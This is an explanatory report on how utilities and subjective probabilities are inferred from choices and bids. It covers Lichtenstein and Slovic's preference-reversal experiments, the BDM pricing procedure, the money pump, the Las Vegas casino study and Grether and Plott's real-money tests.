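# Why choices and bids imply different utilities and subjective probabilities

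## How utilities and probabilities are inferred from choices and from bids

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as common but not undisputed, what people want and what they believe determine what they do. Decision theorists put numbers on both. A utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and a subjective probability measures how likely they think an event is. Nobody can observe either number directly, so economists and psychologists infer both from people's responses to gambles.

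A researcher can ask a person to pick one of two gambles, name the price at which they would sell a gamble they own, name the most they would pay to play it, or rate it on a scale. If all these answers come from the same values and beliefs, the choice of question should make no difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reported a large difference, with people often choosing one gamble of a pair but putting a higher price on the other.

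### Preference, utility and subjective probability

A person prefers one option to another if they would rather have it, and is indifferent if they find the two equally good. A preference order ranks all the available options this way. A utility function, written u, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the person's confidence that something will happen. A roulette wheel also has known chances, and an experimenter usually hopes that the player's confidence matches them, but an election has no known chances. Expected utility theory works with either kind of probability because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, its formalism does not require probability to mean degree of belief rather than objective chance.

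Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise. Its expected utility is the average of the two utilities, weighted by probability:

p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

Subjective expected utility theory holds that people rank gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of a gamble's outcomes weighted by the person's subjective probabilities. Utility need not be proportional to money. If the second thousand dollars matters less to someone than the first, their utility curve flattens as the sums grow, and they will take a sure $1,000 over an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Economists call such a person risk-averse.

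The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in an essay of 1926, sketched a way to get both functions out of preferences alone. Start with a proposition the person does not care about for its own sake, say that a coin lands heads. If they are equally happy to have the better of two prizes ride on heads or on tails, they must think the two equally likely, and heads has a subjective probability of one half. The coin can now measure utilities. Suppose the person is indifferent between "outcome 1 if heads, outcome 4 if tails" and "outcome 2 if heads, outcome 3 if tails". The two gambles then have equal expected utility, the halves cancel, and what remains, as MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, work out, is

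u(1) − u(2) = u(3) − u(4)

Enough comparisons of this kind mark off a utility scale in equal steps. The person's beliefs can then be inferred from these utilities. If the person is indifferent between outcome B for certain and a gamble that gives A if it rains and C if it stays dry, their probability of rain must be (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries with known chances, so that they could define utility without considering beliefs. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, an outcome in between has a utility of p when a person finds it exactly as good as a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) gives an example in which the best outcome is $20, the worst is nothing, and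 a cheeseburger is in between. Someone who finds the cheeseburger as good as a 40% chance of the $20 gives it a utility of 0.4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries obey a short list of axioms ranks those lotteries by the expected value of a utility function of this kind.

Leonard Savage reintroduced subjective probability into decision theory in 1954. His decision maker chooses among acts, and each act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. To find out which of two events a person thinks likelier, an experimenter can offer the same prize on either event and see which one the person would rather bet on. Savage's axioms make these comparisons fine enough to determine a probability for every event. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory bypasses subjective probability, but, as Fishburn notes in a review of these theories, Savage used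 that theory in his own derivation.

According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, preferences in Savage's theory determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique once someone has chosen a zero and a unit, as with temperature. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant changes no ranking. It is therefore meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another, but meaningful to say that the step from $0 to $10 is worth twice the step from $10 to $20.

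This uniqueness holds only among functions that are combined in the expected-utility way. A different formula might fit the same preferences and come closer to how the person actually thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* describes that objection, and also the view that the derived functions need not be the person's real beliefs and desires, but it favors expected utility as the most likely explanation of well-ordered preferences. The more important limit here is that the functions are unique only for a given preference order, which each of these derivations takes as its starting point, so someone must first find out what that order is.

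### What each kind of answer supplies

Count all sums as gains or losses from where the person stands before the gamble comes up, so that u(0) is the utility of staying put. Suppose the person picks the gamble above over another that pays z with probability q and w otherwise. The researcher learns that

p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y) ≥ q·u(z) + (1 − q)·u(w)

A choice implies an inequality that rules out some utility functions but leaves a great many possible, so it takes a long series of choices to narrow the range much.

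A selling bid is more informative. It is the lowest amount b for which the person would give up a gamble they own, and at that amount they do not care whether they keep the gamble or take the money:

u(b) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

A single answer gives an equation. The sum b is also the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

A buying bid is the most the person would pay to play. They hand over b whether they win or lose, so the gamble they would really be playing pays x − b or y − b, and the alternative is to walk away with nothing gained or lost:

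p·u(x − b) + (1 − p)·u(y − b) = u(0)

Selling bids must agree with choices because, if u rises with money, the gamble with the higher expected utility also has the higher selling bid, whatever the shape of the curve. Buying bids need not agree with choices, because the payment shifts every outcome to a different part of the curve. Lichtenstein and Slovic concede this in a footnote that credits the decision analyst Howard Raiffa.

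Suppose a person gains one unit of utility for each dollar won up to $10 and half a unit for each dollar beyond that, and loses one unit for each dollar lost. A gain of $20 then has a utility of 15. Gamble A gives an 80% chance of $10, and Gamble B gives a 50% chance of $20. Both otherwise give nothing.

| | Expected utility | Selling bid | Buying bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
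| Gamble B | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | $7.50 | $10.00 |

This person chooses A over B and asks more to sell A, but would pay more to play B. These responses involve no mistake or inconsistency. When B is free to play, half of its prize lies in the range where dollars count for less. Once the person has paid $10 for a ticket, the whole net win lies in the range where dollars count in full. A win then leaves them $10 up and a loss leaves them $10 down, so the expected utility of playing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as walking away.

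The kinked curve is contrived. A more common assumption is that people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer. Buying bids can still disagree with choices under that assumption, but for pairs like A and B they can do so only in the opposite direction, with the person choosing the riskier gamble but bidding more to play the safer one.

### A running pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic built their experiments on pairs of gambles with nearly the same expected value, which is the average payoff in dollars. This is the pair with which they introduced the idea:

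- The P bet gives a .99 chance to win $4 and a .01 chance to lose $1. Its expected value is .99 × $4 − .01 × $1 = $3.95.
- The $ bet gives a .33 chance to win $16 and a .67 chance to lose $2. Its expected value is .33 × $16 − .67 × $2 = $3.94.

The P bet is named for its high probability of winning, and the $ bet for its large prize. Their average payoffs differ by a cent, but the outcomes of the $ bet lie much further apart, so anyone with a flattening utility curve should choose the P bet. The person with the kinked curve would value the P bet at $3.95 and the $ bet at $2.95, and so would choose the P bet and ask a higher price for it. Someone who loves risk might well choose the $ bet, which expected utility theory also allows, but should then ask more for it too.

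A person might choose the P bet and then ask, say, $5 for the $ bet. The selling-bid equation implies that the $ bet is exactly as good to them as $5 in hand, and their choice implies that the P bet is at least as good as the $ bet. The P bet would then have to be worth at least $5 to them, but it never pays more than $4. No utility function on which more money is better fits both answers, whatever the subjective probabilities, because even certainty of winning could not make the P bet worth more than $4.

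Suppose one researcher sees only the person's price and another sees only the choice. For simplicity, both assume that utility is proportional to money and that the person takes the P bet's odds at face value. Each then solves for π, the person's subjective probability of winning the $ bet. The researcher with the price writes 16π − 2(1 − π) = 5 and gets π = .39. The researcher with the choice writes 16π − 2(1 − π) ≤ 3.95 and concludes that π is no higher than about .33. They could instead assume that the person accepts the stated odds and attribute the whole difference to the utility curve. The price would then suggest a taste for risk, while the choice would be consistent with risk aversion. Each analysis is sound on its own data, but the theory allows a person only one utility function and one probability function, whichever question they are answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore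 advised suspicion towards utilities and probabilities inferred from bids or from choices.

### How to get an honest price

All this supposes that the stated price is the true one. A seller in a market has good reason to ask for more than the lowest sum they would accept, and a participant may carry that habit into the laboratory. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, devised a procedure that takes the reason away. Experimenters call it the BDM procedure, after the initials, and it runs as follows:

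1. The participant owns a gamble and states the lowest price at which they would sell it.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel.
3. If the offer equals or exceeds the stated price, the participant sells and receives the amount of the offer.
4. If the offer falls short of the stated price, there is no sale and the participant plays the gamble.

The third step matters most because the stated price decides whether a sale takes place, but not how much the seller receives. The seller therefore cannot get a better offer by stating a higher price. Suppose a ticket is worth exactly $4 to its owner, and the offer is equally likely to be $0.50, $1.50, $2.50 and so on up to $7.50.

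| Stated price | Offers that lead to a sale | Average worth of the result |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (too low) | $2.50 and above | $4.75 |
| $4 (the true value) | $4.50 and above | $5.00 |
| $6 (too high) | $6.50 and above | $4.75 |

The owner who says $6 turns down offers of $4.50 and $5.50 and keeps a ticket worth $4. The owner who says $2 has to sell the ticket for $2.50 or $3.50. Each mistake costs 25 cents on average. The honest price does at least as well as the false one at every offer and better at some, so the argument doesn't depend on the averages.

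Healy recommends explaining the BDM procedure to participants as a list of plain choices. Each line offers the item or a sum of money, starting at one cent and rising by a cent per line to some large sum. The experimenter picks one line at random, and the participant gets whatever they chose on that line. Since nearly everybody takes the item at the top of the list and the money at the bottom, the experimenter only needs to ask where they would switch. A participant who misstates the switch point chooses the worse option on some lines and gains nothing on the others. Described this way, a BDM price summarizes many choices between a gamble and a sure sum, which makes it hard to see how prices and choices could be inconsistent.

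In their third experiment, where participants played for money, Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the logic at length to each participant individually. They made a separate table of 36 possible offers for every bet, one for each number on the wheel, and ran up to a dozen practice rounds. They also suggested that participants check each price by asking themselves whether they would rather play the bet or get that price for it. A clear preference either way meant the price was wrong.

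Lichtenstein and Slovic later took the procedure to a casino in Las Vegas, where the right to refuse a bad offer gave players an advantage. According to their 1972 paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a player who priced each bet at its expected value would sell about half the bets, play the other half, and come out two chips per bet ahead of the expected value. The dealer cancelled this advantage exactly by collecting an entrance fee of 16 chips before every eight bets.

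The guarantee of honesty assumes that the participant never prefers a dominated gamble, one that does no better than some alternative whatever the draw and worse in some cases. This is a mild assumption when the item for sale is a cheeseburger. When the item is itself a gamble, the random offer turns the whole task into a gamble over gambles. Healy points out that if people reduce such a compound gamble to its overall chances, the assumption holds only for people who already obey expected utility theory. An experimenter who uses BDM prices to test expected utility therefore partly relies on the theory under test, and economists later emphasized this when they disputed the reversals.

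### Procedure invariance

Inferring utilities and probabilities from choices and bids rests on the assumption that normatively equivalent ways of asking for preferences should produce the same preference order. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, called this procedure invariance and compared it to physical measurement. One can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each separately, and we expect both methods to agree because the stones have their weights before anyone measures them. Choosing between two gambles corresponds to using the balance, and pricing each gamble by itself corresponds to weighing the stones separately. If a person prefers gamble A to gamble B, their lowest selling price for A should therefore exceed their lowest selling price for B (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990,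 *The Causes of Preference Reversal*).

The assumption is not among the usual axioms. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, identify four substantive principles underlying expected utility theory. Cancellation means ignoring any state of the world in which the options have the same outcome. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Dominance means never choosing an option that is worse in some state and better in none. Invariance requires that different descriptions of the same problem lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman remark that theorists assume invariance tacitly rather than stating it as a testable axiom. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, adds procedure invariance and holds that a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising utility unless both kinds of invariance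 hold.

Procedure invariance goes unstated because the axioms are conditions on a preference relation that the mathematics takes as given. The relation acquires empirical meaning only when a researcher decides what counts as evidence of it, be it a choice, a price or a rating. A person's choices and prices could each satisfy all of Savage's axioms yet rank the same gambles differently. Savage's theorem would then yield two utility functions and two probability functions for one person, each unique, and the axioms would not determine which pair is the person's own.

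Procedure invariance applies only to equivalent procedures. A buying bid and a choice put the person in different financial positions, as gambles A and B showed, so a mismatch between them need not violate it. A selling bid and a choice compare the same outcomes from the same starting point, so under expected utility theory they must agree.

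## The 1971 experiments of Lichtenstein and Slovic

Lichtenstein and Slovic looked for preference reversals because their earlier work implied that reversals should exist. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (1968, reprinted in 2006), they described a simple gamble by four quantities: the chance of winning, the amount to win, the chance of losing and the amount to lose. They argued that people attend most to the quantities they believe matter for the decision. Someone who has little money and greatly fears losing it may look almost only at the amount to lose.

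According to Slovic's later summary of the 1968 results, choices and ratings of attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities, while buying and selling prices depended mainly on the dollar amounts. Prices correlated most with the amount to win when participants liked a bet, and with the amount to lose when they disliked it.

*The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles* (Bateman, Dent and colleagues, 2007) also found that ratings depended more on the chance of winning than on the size of the prize. In the study, 297 students at the University of Oregon each rated one gamble on a scale from 0 to 20. The average rating rose from 6.4 to 14.0 as the chance of winning increased fourfold, from 7/36 to 28/36. It rose only from 9.4 to 10.8 when the prize increased fourfold, from $3 to $12.

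If people choose bets by their probabilities and price them by their payoffs, they should often choose a P bet over a $ bet of equal expected value but ask more for the $ bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this prediction in three experiments. In each, participants first chose between paired bets and later priced every bet separately.

### Selling bids, buying bids and real play

Experiment I compared choices with selling bids. The participants were 173 male undergraduates, who were paid for their time but only imagined gambling. They chose between the bets in 12 pairs and marked the strength of each preference on a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong". After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to each bet and stated a selling bid for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic report results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and say that the other six gave virtually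 identical results. The running example is one of the six reported pairs. Another paired an 80% chance of $4 with a 10% chance of $40, with small losses otherwise. Both of those bets had an expected value of $3.10.

Participants chose the P bet about half the time, but 70% of them never priced a P bet above the $ bet paired with it. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 144 participants never showed it.

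Indifference between the bets does not seem to explain why people chose one and priced the other higher. Participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 out of 4 on average, and 65% never used the "slight" rating. Those who chose the P bet gave similar ratings whether they later priced the $ bet higher (3.10) or the P bet higher (3.06).

In Experiment II, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying bids instead of selling bids. They expected fewer reversals, because people offer less as buyers than they demand as sellers, which limits how much they overprice the $ bets. They recruited 74 students and report results for 66, without explaining the difference. The students chose between the two bets in each of 49 pairs, matched in expected value, and then priced each bet. As in the first experiment, they did not play the bets.

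In Experiment I, selling bids for $ bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, a large excess for bets with expected values between $1.40 and $4.45. In Experiment II, buying bids for $ bets averaged 4 cents below expected value. Bids for P bets averaged 7 cents below expected value in Experiment I and 44 cents below in Experiment II. Predicted reversals were less common in Experiment II and unpredicted ones more common, but 46 of the 66 students still made predicted reversals at a higher rate than unpredicted ones. The switch to buying bids may not explain all of the change, because the bets also differed, with a largest prize of $40 in Experiment I and $10 in Experiment II.

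Expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying bids but none with selling bids, yet Lichtenstein and Slovic found more reversals with selling bids. The theory therefore does not help explain the difference.

The 49 pairs varied enough to show which features of the bets affected choices and which affected bids. The difference between the two bets' possible losses correlated .82 with the number of students who chose the P bet. Students chose it 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P bet did. The difference in losses had no comparable effect on bids. The ratio of the two prizes, which ranged from 1.3 to 100, correlated .55 with the number of students who bid more for the $ bet, but −.03 with the number who chose the P bet.

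| How the bets in a pair differed | Effect on choices | Effect on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to lose | Strong (r = .82) | No differential effect |
| Amount to win | None (r = −.03) | Moderate (r = .55) |

These correlations add a different kind of evidence to the reversals, because careless answers would weaken the influence of every feature but would not make losses matter only for choices and prizes only for bids. They also modify the 1968 finding, because choices here correlated with the amount to lose. Experiment II could reveal little about the influence of probabilities, which varied too little from pair to pair. In the pair with the most reversals, 40 among 66 students, the $ bet had both a much larger prize than the P bet ($9.20 against $1.10) and a much larger possible loss ($2.00 against 10 cents), which is consistent with the correlations.

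In Experiment III, fourteen male undergraduates took part one at a time and played the bets for real, after the long explanation of the BDM procedure described earlier. The stakes were in points, which the experimenter converted to money at the end on a scale the players had not seen, with a minimum of 80 cents and a maximum of $8. Each participant chose a bet from each of the six pairs three times. In the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his two earlier choices and asked for a final one, which determined the bet he would play. The pricing task followed the same routine, with a reminder of the first two prices before the third.

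Even so, in their final answers, six of the 14 subjects reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and another five did so some of the time. The subjects took care over each answer, so inattention is an unlikely cause. The money was a weaker safeguard against careless answers, because the subjects didn't know what a point was worth and couldn't go home with less than 80 cents.

Each pair of bets allows four combinations of answers. The table shows the share of all answers in each combination and the letter Lichtenstein and Slovic use for it.

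| Chose | Bid more for | | Exp. I (selling) | Exp. II (buying) | Exp. III (selling, real play) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | P bet | a | .085 | .261 | .250 |
| P bet | $ bet | b (predicted reversal) | .425 | .271 | .321 |
| $ bet | P bet | c (unpredicted reversal) | .031 | .127 | .048 |
| $ bet | $ bet | d | .459 | .341 | .381 |

After choosing the P bet, participants bid more for the $ bet 83% of the time in Experiment I, 51% in Experiment II and 56% in Experiment III. After choosing the $ bet, they bid more for the P bet 6%, 27% and 11% of the time.

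### Why no single pair of functions fits

V(G) is a person's subjective expected utility of a gamble G, and b(G) is their selling bid for it. Suppose that the same utility function u and the same probability function apply to both choosing and bidding.

1. The person chooses the P bet over the $ bet, so V(P) ≥ V($).
2. A selling bid is the sum that is exactly as good as the gamble, so u(b(P)) = V(P) and u(b($)) = V($).
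3. It follows that u(b(P)) ≥ u(b($)).
4. More money is better, so u rises with money, and therefore b(P) ≥ b($).

The chosen bet must get a selling bid at least as high as the other bet's. This holds whatever the shape of the utility curve, and even if the subjective probabilities differ from the odds the experimenter stated. The person may greatly exaggerate small chances, as long as they do so equally in both tasks.

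The argument applies to expected utility theory and to any other theory in which a person gives each gamble a single value and uses it both to choose and to set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic could therefore say that reversals "violate every existing theory of decision making". A theory can be consistent with reversals only if it allows a gamble's value to change with the question asked or with the alternative on offer. Economists later proposed theories in which the value depends on the alternative.

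Lichtenstein and Slovic were suspicious of utilities and subjective probabilities inferred from people's responses. If people evaluate bets differently when choosing than when bidding, functions fitted to their choices will partly reflect how they choose and will mispredict their bids, and vice versa.

The argument shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which one to correct. Suppose someone chooses the P bet of the running pair but prices it at $3.90 and the $ bet at $5. They could make their answers consistent by lowering the price of the $ bet to $3.90 or less, or by choosing the $ bet instead. Slovic points out that calling a bet overpriced describes only the direction of the gap between price and choice. It does not make the choice the person's true preference, even though the prices of the $ bets look so inflated.

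### Whether mistakes could explain the reversals

People sometimes give answers they don't mean, and these errors alone will produce some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic built a simple model to see whether errors could produce all of them. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, and assume that this preference is the same in both tasks. Let r be the probability of an error in choosing, and s the probability of an error in pricing that puts the two prices in the wrong order.

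A predicted reversal can then come about in two ways. The person may truly prefer the P bet, choose it, and misprice the pair, or may truly prefer the $ bet, choose wrongly, and price the pair correctly. Adding the two probabilities gives cell b, and the same reasoning gives the others:

a = p(1 − r)(1 − s) + (1 − p)rs

b = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

c = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

d = prs + (1 − p)(1 − r)(1 − s)

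The error rates are unknown, but they cancel. Multiplying out, ad − bc equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s), while (a + d) − (b + c) equals (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). Dividing one by the other leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The formula printed in the 1971 paper has the denominator the other way round, which would make the result negative. This must be a misprint, since the values that Lichtenstein and Slovic report are positive. For Experiment I the calculation is

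p(1 − p) = (.085 × .459 − .425 × .031) / (.544 − .456) = .0258 / .088 ≈ .29

But p(1 − p) can never exceed .25, the value it takes when p is one half. No probability solves the equation, so errors of this kind cannot account for the answers. The cells of the other two experiments give about .27 and .31, which are also too high. (The paper lists .315 for Experiment II and .270 for Experiment III, apparently in the wrong order.)

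All three values are fairly close to .25, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked whether p might be one half and the differences from .25 due to chance. If so, predicted and unpredicted reversals should be equally common, whatever the error rates. In Experiment I, predicted reversals made up 42.5% of answers and unpredicted reversals 3.1%, and a statistical test rejected equality in all three experiments.

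A simpler argument also shows why the model fails. As long as people err less than half the time, errors can shrink a majority but cannot turn it into a minority. So if most people truly preferred the P bet, most would choose it and most would bid more for it. In all three experiments, however, participants chose the P bet more than half the time but bid more for it less than half the time: 51% and 12% in Experiment I, 53% and 39% in Experiment II, and 57% and 30% in Experiment III.

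The 51% in Experiment I is so close to an even split that one version of the model nearly fits the data. If almost everyone truly preferred the $ bet, priced the bets accordingly, and chose at random, cells a and c would each hold .058 of the answers and cells b and d would each hold .442, all within three percentage points of the observed shares. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test does not cover this case, because it assumes that p is one half. But the strength ratings are evidence against it, since people choosing at random should not report moderate to strong preferences. Random choices would also bear no relation to prices, whereas participants priced the P bet higher 17% of the time after choosing it and 6% of the time after rejecting it. The case fits the other two experiments worse, missing some cells by about 7 points in Experiment II and 10 in Experiment III. The model is crude, however,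 with a single error rate per task, and later researchers have allowed for noise more flexibly.

### How people arrive at a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. Someone choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature, chance against chance and loss against loss, with no natural starting point. Someone pricing a single attractive bet starts from the amount to win, because it is already a sum of money, and adjusts it downwards for the chance of not winning and for the possible loss. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment.

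The adjustment is hard to get right because a probability does not translate easily into dollars. Some participants took a fixed sum off the prize. Others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and ignored the amount they could lose.

In the pair of bets used as the running example, a person who wanted to price the bets at their expected values would have to adjust down by 5 cents from the $4 prize of the P bet, but by $12.06 from the $16 prize of the $ bet. If they made only nine tenths of each adjustment, only the price of the $ bet would be noticeably wrong. They would price the P bet at about $3.96, less than a cent too high, and the $ bet at about $5.15, which is $1.21 too high.

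Anchoring is consistent with the influence of prizes on bids in Experiment II, but it can't fully explain how high the bids were. Buyers saw the amount to win just as sellers did, yet the buyers' average bid for a $ bet was no higher than its expected value. Something else, perhaps caution about paying, must have lowered their bids.

After Experiment III, the experimenters interviewed the 11 participants who had made predicted reversals and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Several remarks fit the idea that choosing and bidding are separate processes. One man defended his price for a $ bet by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he conceded that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when bidding. Another said his judgment of a bet had changed when he priced it alone "because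 it wasn't being compared with something". People who have just learned that their answers conflict may invent a reason, so these remarks are weaker evidence than the correlations from Experiment II.

One interview survives in detail, which Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates to May 1968. The participant was a male college student who had faced this report's example pair of bets, with payoffs in points. Bet A, the $ bet, gave 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B, the P bet, gave 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points and otherwise lost 100. He had chosen B all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B.

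In Lichtenstein and Slovic's published transcript, the subject explains both prices. He priced A at 550 because he had roughly a one-third chance of winning 1,600. This leaves out the possible loss, which lowers the bet's average payoff by about 104 points. He priced B at its full prize and would have gone higher if the bet had paid more. Lichtenstein told him that his answers were contradictory because he chose B but valued A more. He replied that perhaps he just liked "to go with the sure thing".

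### The money pump

When argument failed, the experimenters described a money pump, a series of trades that drains money from a person who acts on inconsistent preferences. It uses only the participant's own answers. Suppose he priced the $ bet at X points and the P bet at Y points, where X is larger than Y, but chose the P bet. The experimenter starts with both bets.

1. The participant says the $ bet is worth X points, so he buys it for X.
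2. He would rather play the P bet, so he trades the $ bet for it.
3. He says the P bet is worth Y points, so he sells it back for Y.

The experimenter now has both bets again, along with X − Y of the participant's points, and can start over, though nobody has played either bet. In the 1968 interview, Lichtenstein sold the student A for 550 points, gave him B in exchange for A, and bought B back for 401, one point more than he had asked, which left her 149 points ahead. The student remarked during the trades that he was losing money, and he asked how many times they would go through this.

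The student now accepted that his answers were inconsistent, but he did not want to change any of them. To be consistent, he would have had to price A at 399 or less, and he was unwilling to sell it for that. He also would not have been happier playing A than B. He said he might change something if he had more time to think, but the published transcript ends with all three answers unchanged.

Of the 11 men interviewed, six changed one or more answers after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets. The experimenters pressed harder the longer a participant held out, so the fact that nine gave way does not show that people generally want to be consistent. But some reversals are not simple slips, since two men stood by theirs after a full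 explanation.

The first trade in the money pump also requires the participant to buy the $ bet at X, although he had said only that he would sell it at that price. People usually demand more as sellers than they will pay as buyers, and someone who would not pay X for the $ bet never enters the cycle. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not insist that their participants were irrational. They suggested that rough methods of pricing may save effort and do little harm in a world that, unlike their experiments, is not set up to exploit them.

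### The casino in Las Vegas

College students playing for a few dollars may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with gamblers on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino and published the results in 1973. A professional dealer ran the game using a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks he started 86 games, which took one to four hours to finish. The analysis covers the 53 completed games, played by 44 people. Seven of the players were Las Vegas dealers, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

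Players chose from 20 pairs of bets, played the bets they had chosen, and then priced all 40 bets under the BDM procedure. Ten pairs had positive expected values. The other ten were the same bets with gains and losses exchanged, so they had negative expected values. For an unfavorable bet, players could state how many chips they would pay the dealer to avoid it. The dealer refused any price above the most a bet could pay.

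With favorable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times out of 484 and then priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. After choosing the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 10% of the time. In one pair, the P bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and the $ bet offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79. Of the players who chose the P bet in that pair, 87% asked more for the $ bet.

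The experiments also tested anchoring with unfavorable bets. If people price a bet they dislike by starting from the amount they could lose, they should offer too much to escape the $ bet, which has the large possible loss. They should therefore sometimes choose the $ bet but price the P bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic found this reversal in 85 of the 112 cases (76%) in which players chose the $ bet. The result helps to rule out two other explanations for the reversals with favorable bets. Players might have asked high prices because they thought it gave them an advantage over the dealer, or because they would rather play than sell. With unfavorable bets, both motives would have worked against the predicted reversals.

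However, the 76% for unfavorable pairs is less secure than the 81% for favorable pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out pairs in which a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one, because they expected a different anchor for each. Among the unfavorable pairs, this removed 134 cases in which the $ bet had the higher price, none of which could have been a predicted reversal. If the players had chosen the $ bet in all 134, including these cases would cut the rate to 35%. Only 46 cases were removed from the favorable pairs, and the rate there would still be 67% under the worst-case assumption about them.

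Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the source of the bias "appears to be cognitive, not motivational". The gamblers at the casino were experienced and played with their own money, but the sums were modest. Players could set the value of a chip anywhere from 5 cents to $5. In 50 of the 53 completed games they chose 5 or 10 cents, and nobody chose more than 25 cents. The average loss was $2.36.

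## Grether and Plott's test with real money, and what markets change

Most participants in the first experiments only imagined gambling, and the gamblers in Las Vegas played for small sums. Economists could therefore hope that reversals came from the way psychologists ran experiments, and would vanish once people had good reason to think carefully. Economic theory assumes that people maximize something, but David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at the California Institute of Technology, saw that if the reversals were genuine, people might not be doing so even in a simple choice between two bets. In 1979 they published two experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics".

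### Ruling out the alternatives

Grether and Plott listed the explanations that might account for the earlier results and built their experiments to exclude them. These were the main ones:

| Explanation | How it could produce reversals | Design feature meant to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | People have no reason to report their true preferences, or to make the effort of working them out | One group played for real dollars and another received a flat fee |
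| Income effects | Winnings from earlier bets change a person's attitude to risk | The experimenters carried out only one decision, drawn at random at the end |
| Indifference | People who must choose between equally good bets pick one arbitrarily | Participants could say that they did not care which bet they got |
| Strategic pricing | Sellers ask for more than their minimum out of habit | The second experiment also asked for prices without any mention of selling |
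| Confusion | People misunderstand the BDM procedure | The instructions showed by example how a false price hurts the seller |
| Distrust of psychologists | People expect deception and try to guess the purpose | Economists ran the sessions |
| Unsophisticated participants | Psychology students may be unusual | The volunteers came from economics and political science classes |

The first experiment used the six pairs of bets from Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, now in dollars. One was the pair from the 1968 interview, with each point worth a cent. The 44 people in the flat-fee group each received $7 whatever they answered. The other 46 participants' pay depended on their decisions. Each person made six choices and stated 12 prices, so for those 46, each decision had a 1 in 18 chance of affecting their pay.

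When subjects in the flat-fee group chose a P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time. Subjects in the real-play group did so 70% of the time. Grether and Plott concluded that the phenomenon persisted and was stronger. Leaving out ties and declared indifference raises both percentages slightly, so indifference does not explain the pattern either.

In the second experiment, Grether and Plott compared selling prices with answers to a more neutral question, which asked for the exact sum that the participant found as good as the bet. *Preference Reversal*, Braga's (2003) review of this literature, reports that the change of wording made little difference to the number of reversals. Grether and Plott rejected the explanations they had hoped to confirm and accepted that people evaluate bets differently when choosing than when pricing.

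### Whether money made reversals stronger

Whether money made reversals more common depends on how one calculates their rate. Grether and Plott divided the number of predicted reversals by the number of times participants chose the P bet. Braga also divides it by the total number of answers and by the number of times participants priced the $ bet higher. For unpredicted reversals, the corresponding divisors are the number of times participants chose the $ bet, the total number of answers, and the number of times they priced the P bet higher.

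| Reversals as a share of | Predicted: flat fee | Predicted: real play | Unpredicted: flat fee | Unpredicted: real play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the bet in question | 59.2% | 72.6% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| All answers | 29.0% | 26.4% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| Cases with the same price order | 39.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% | 45.8% |

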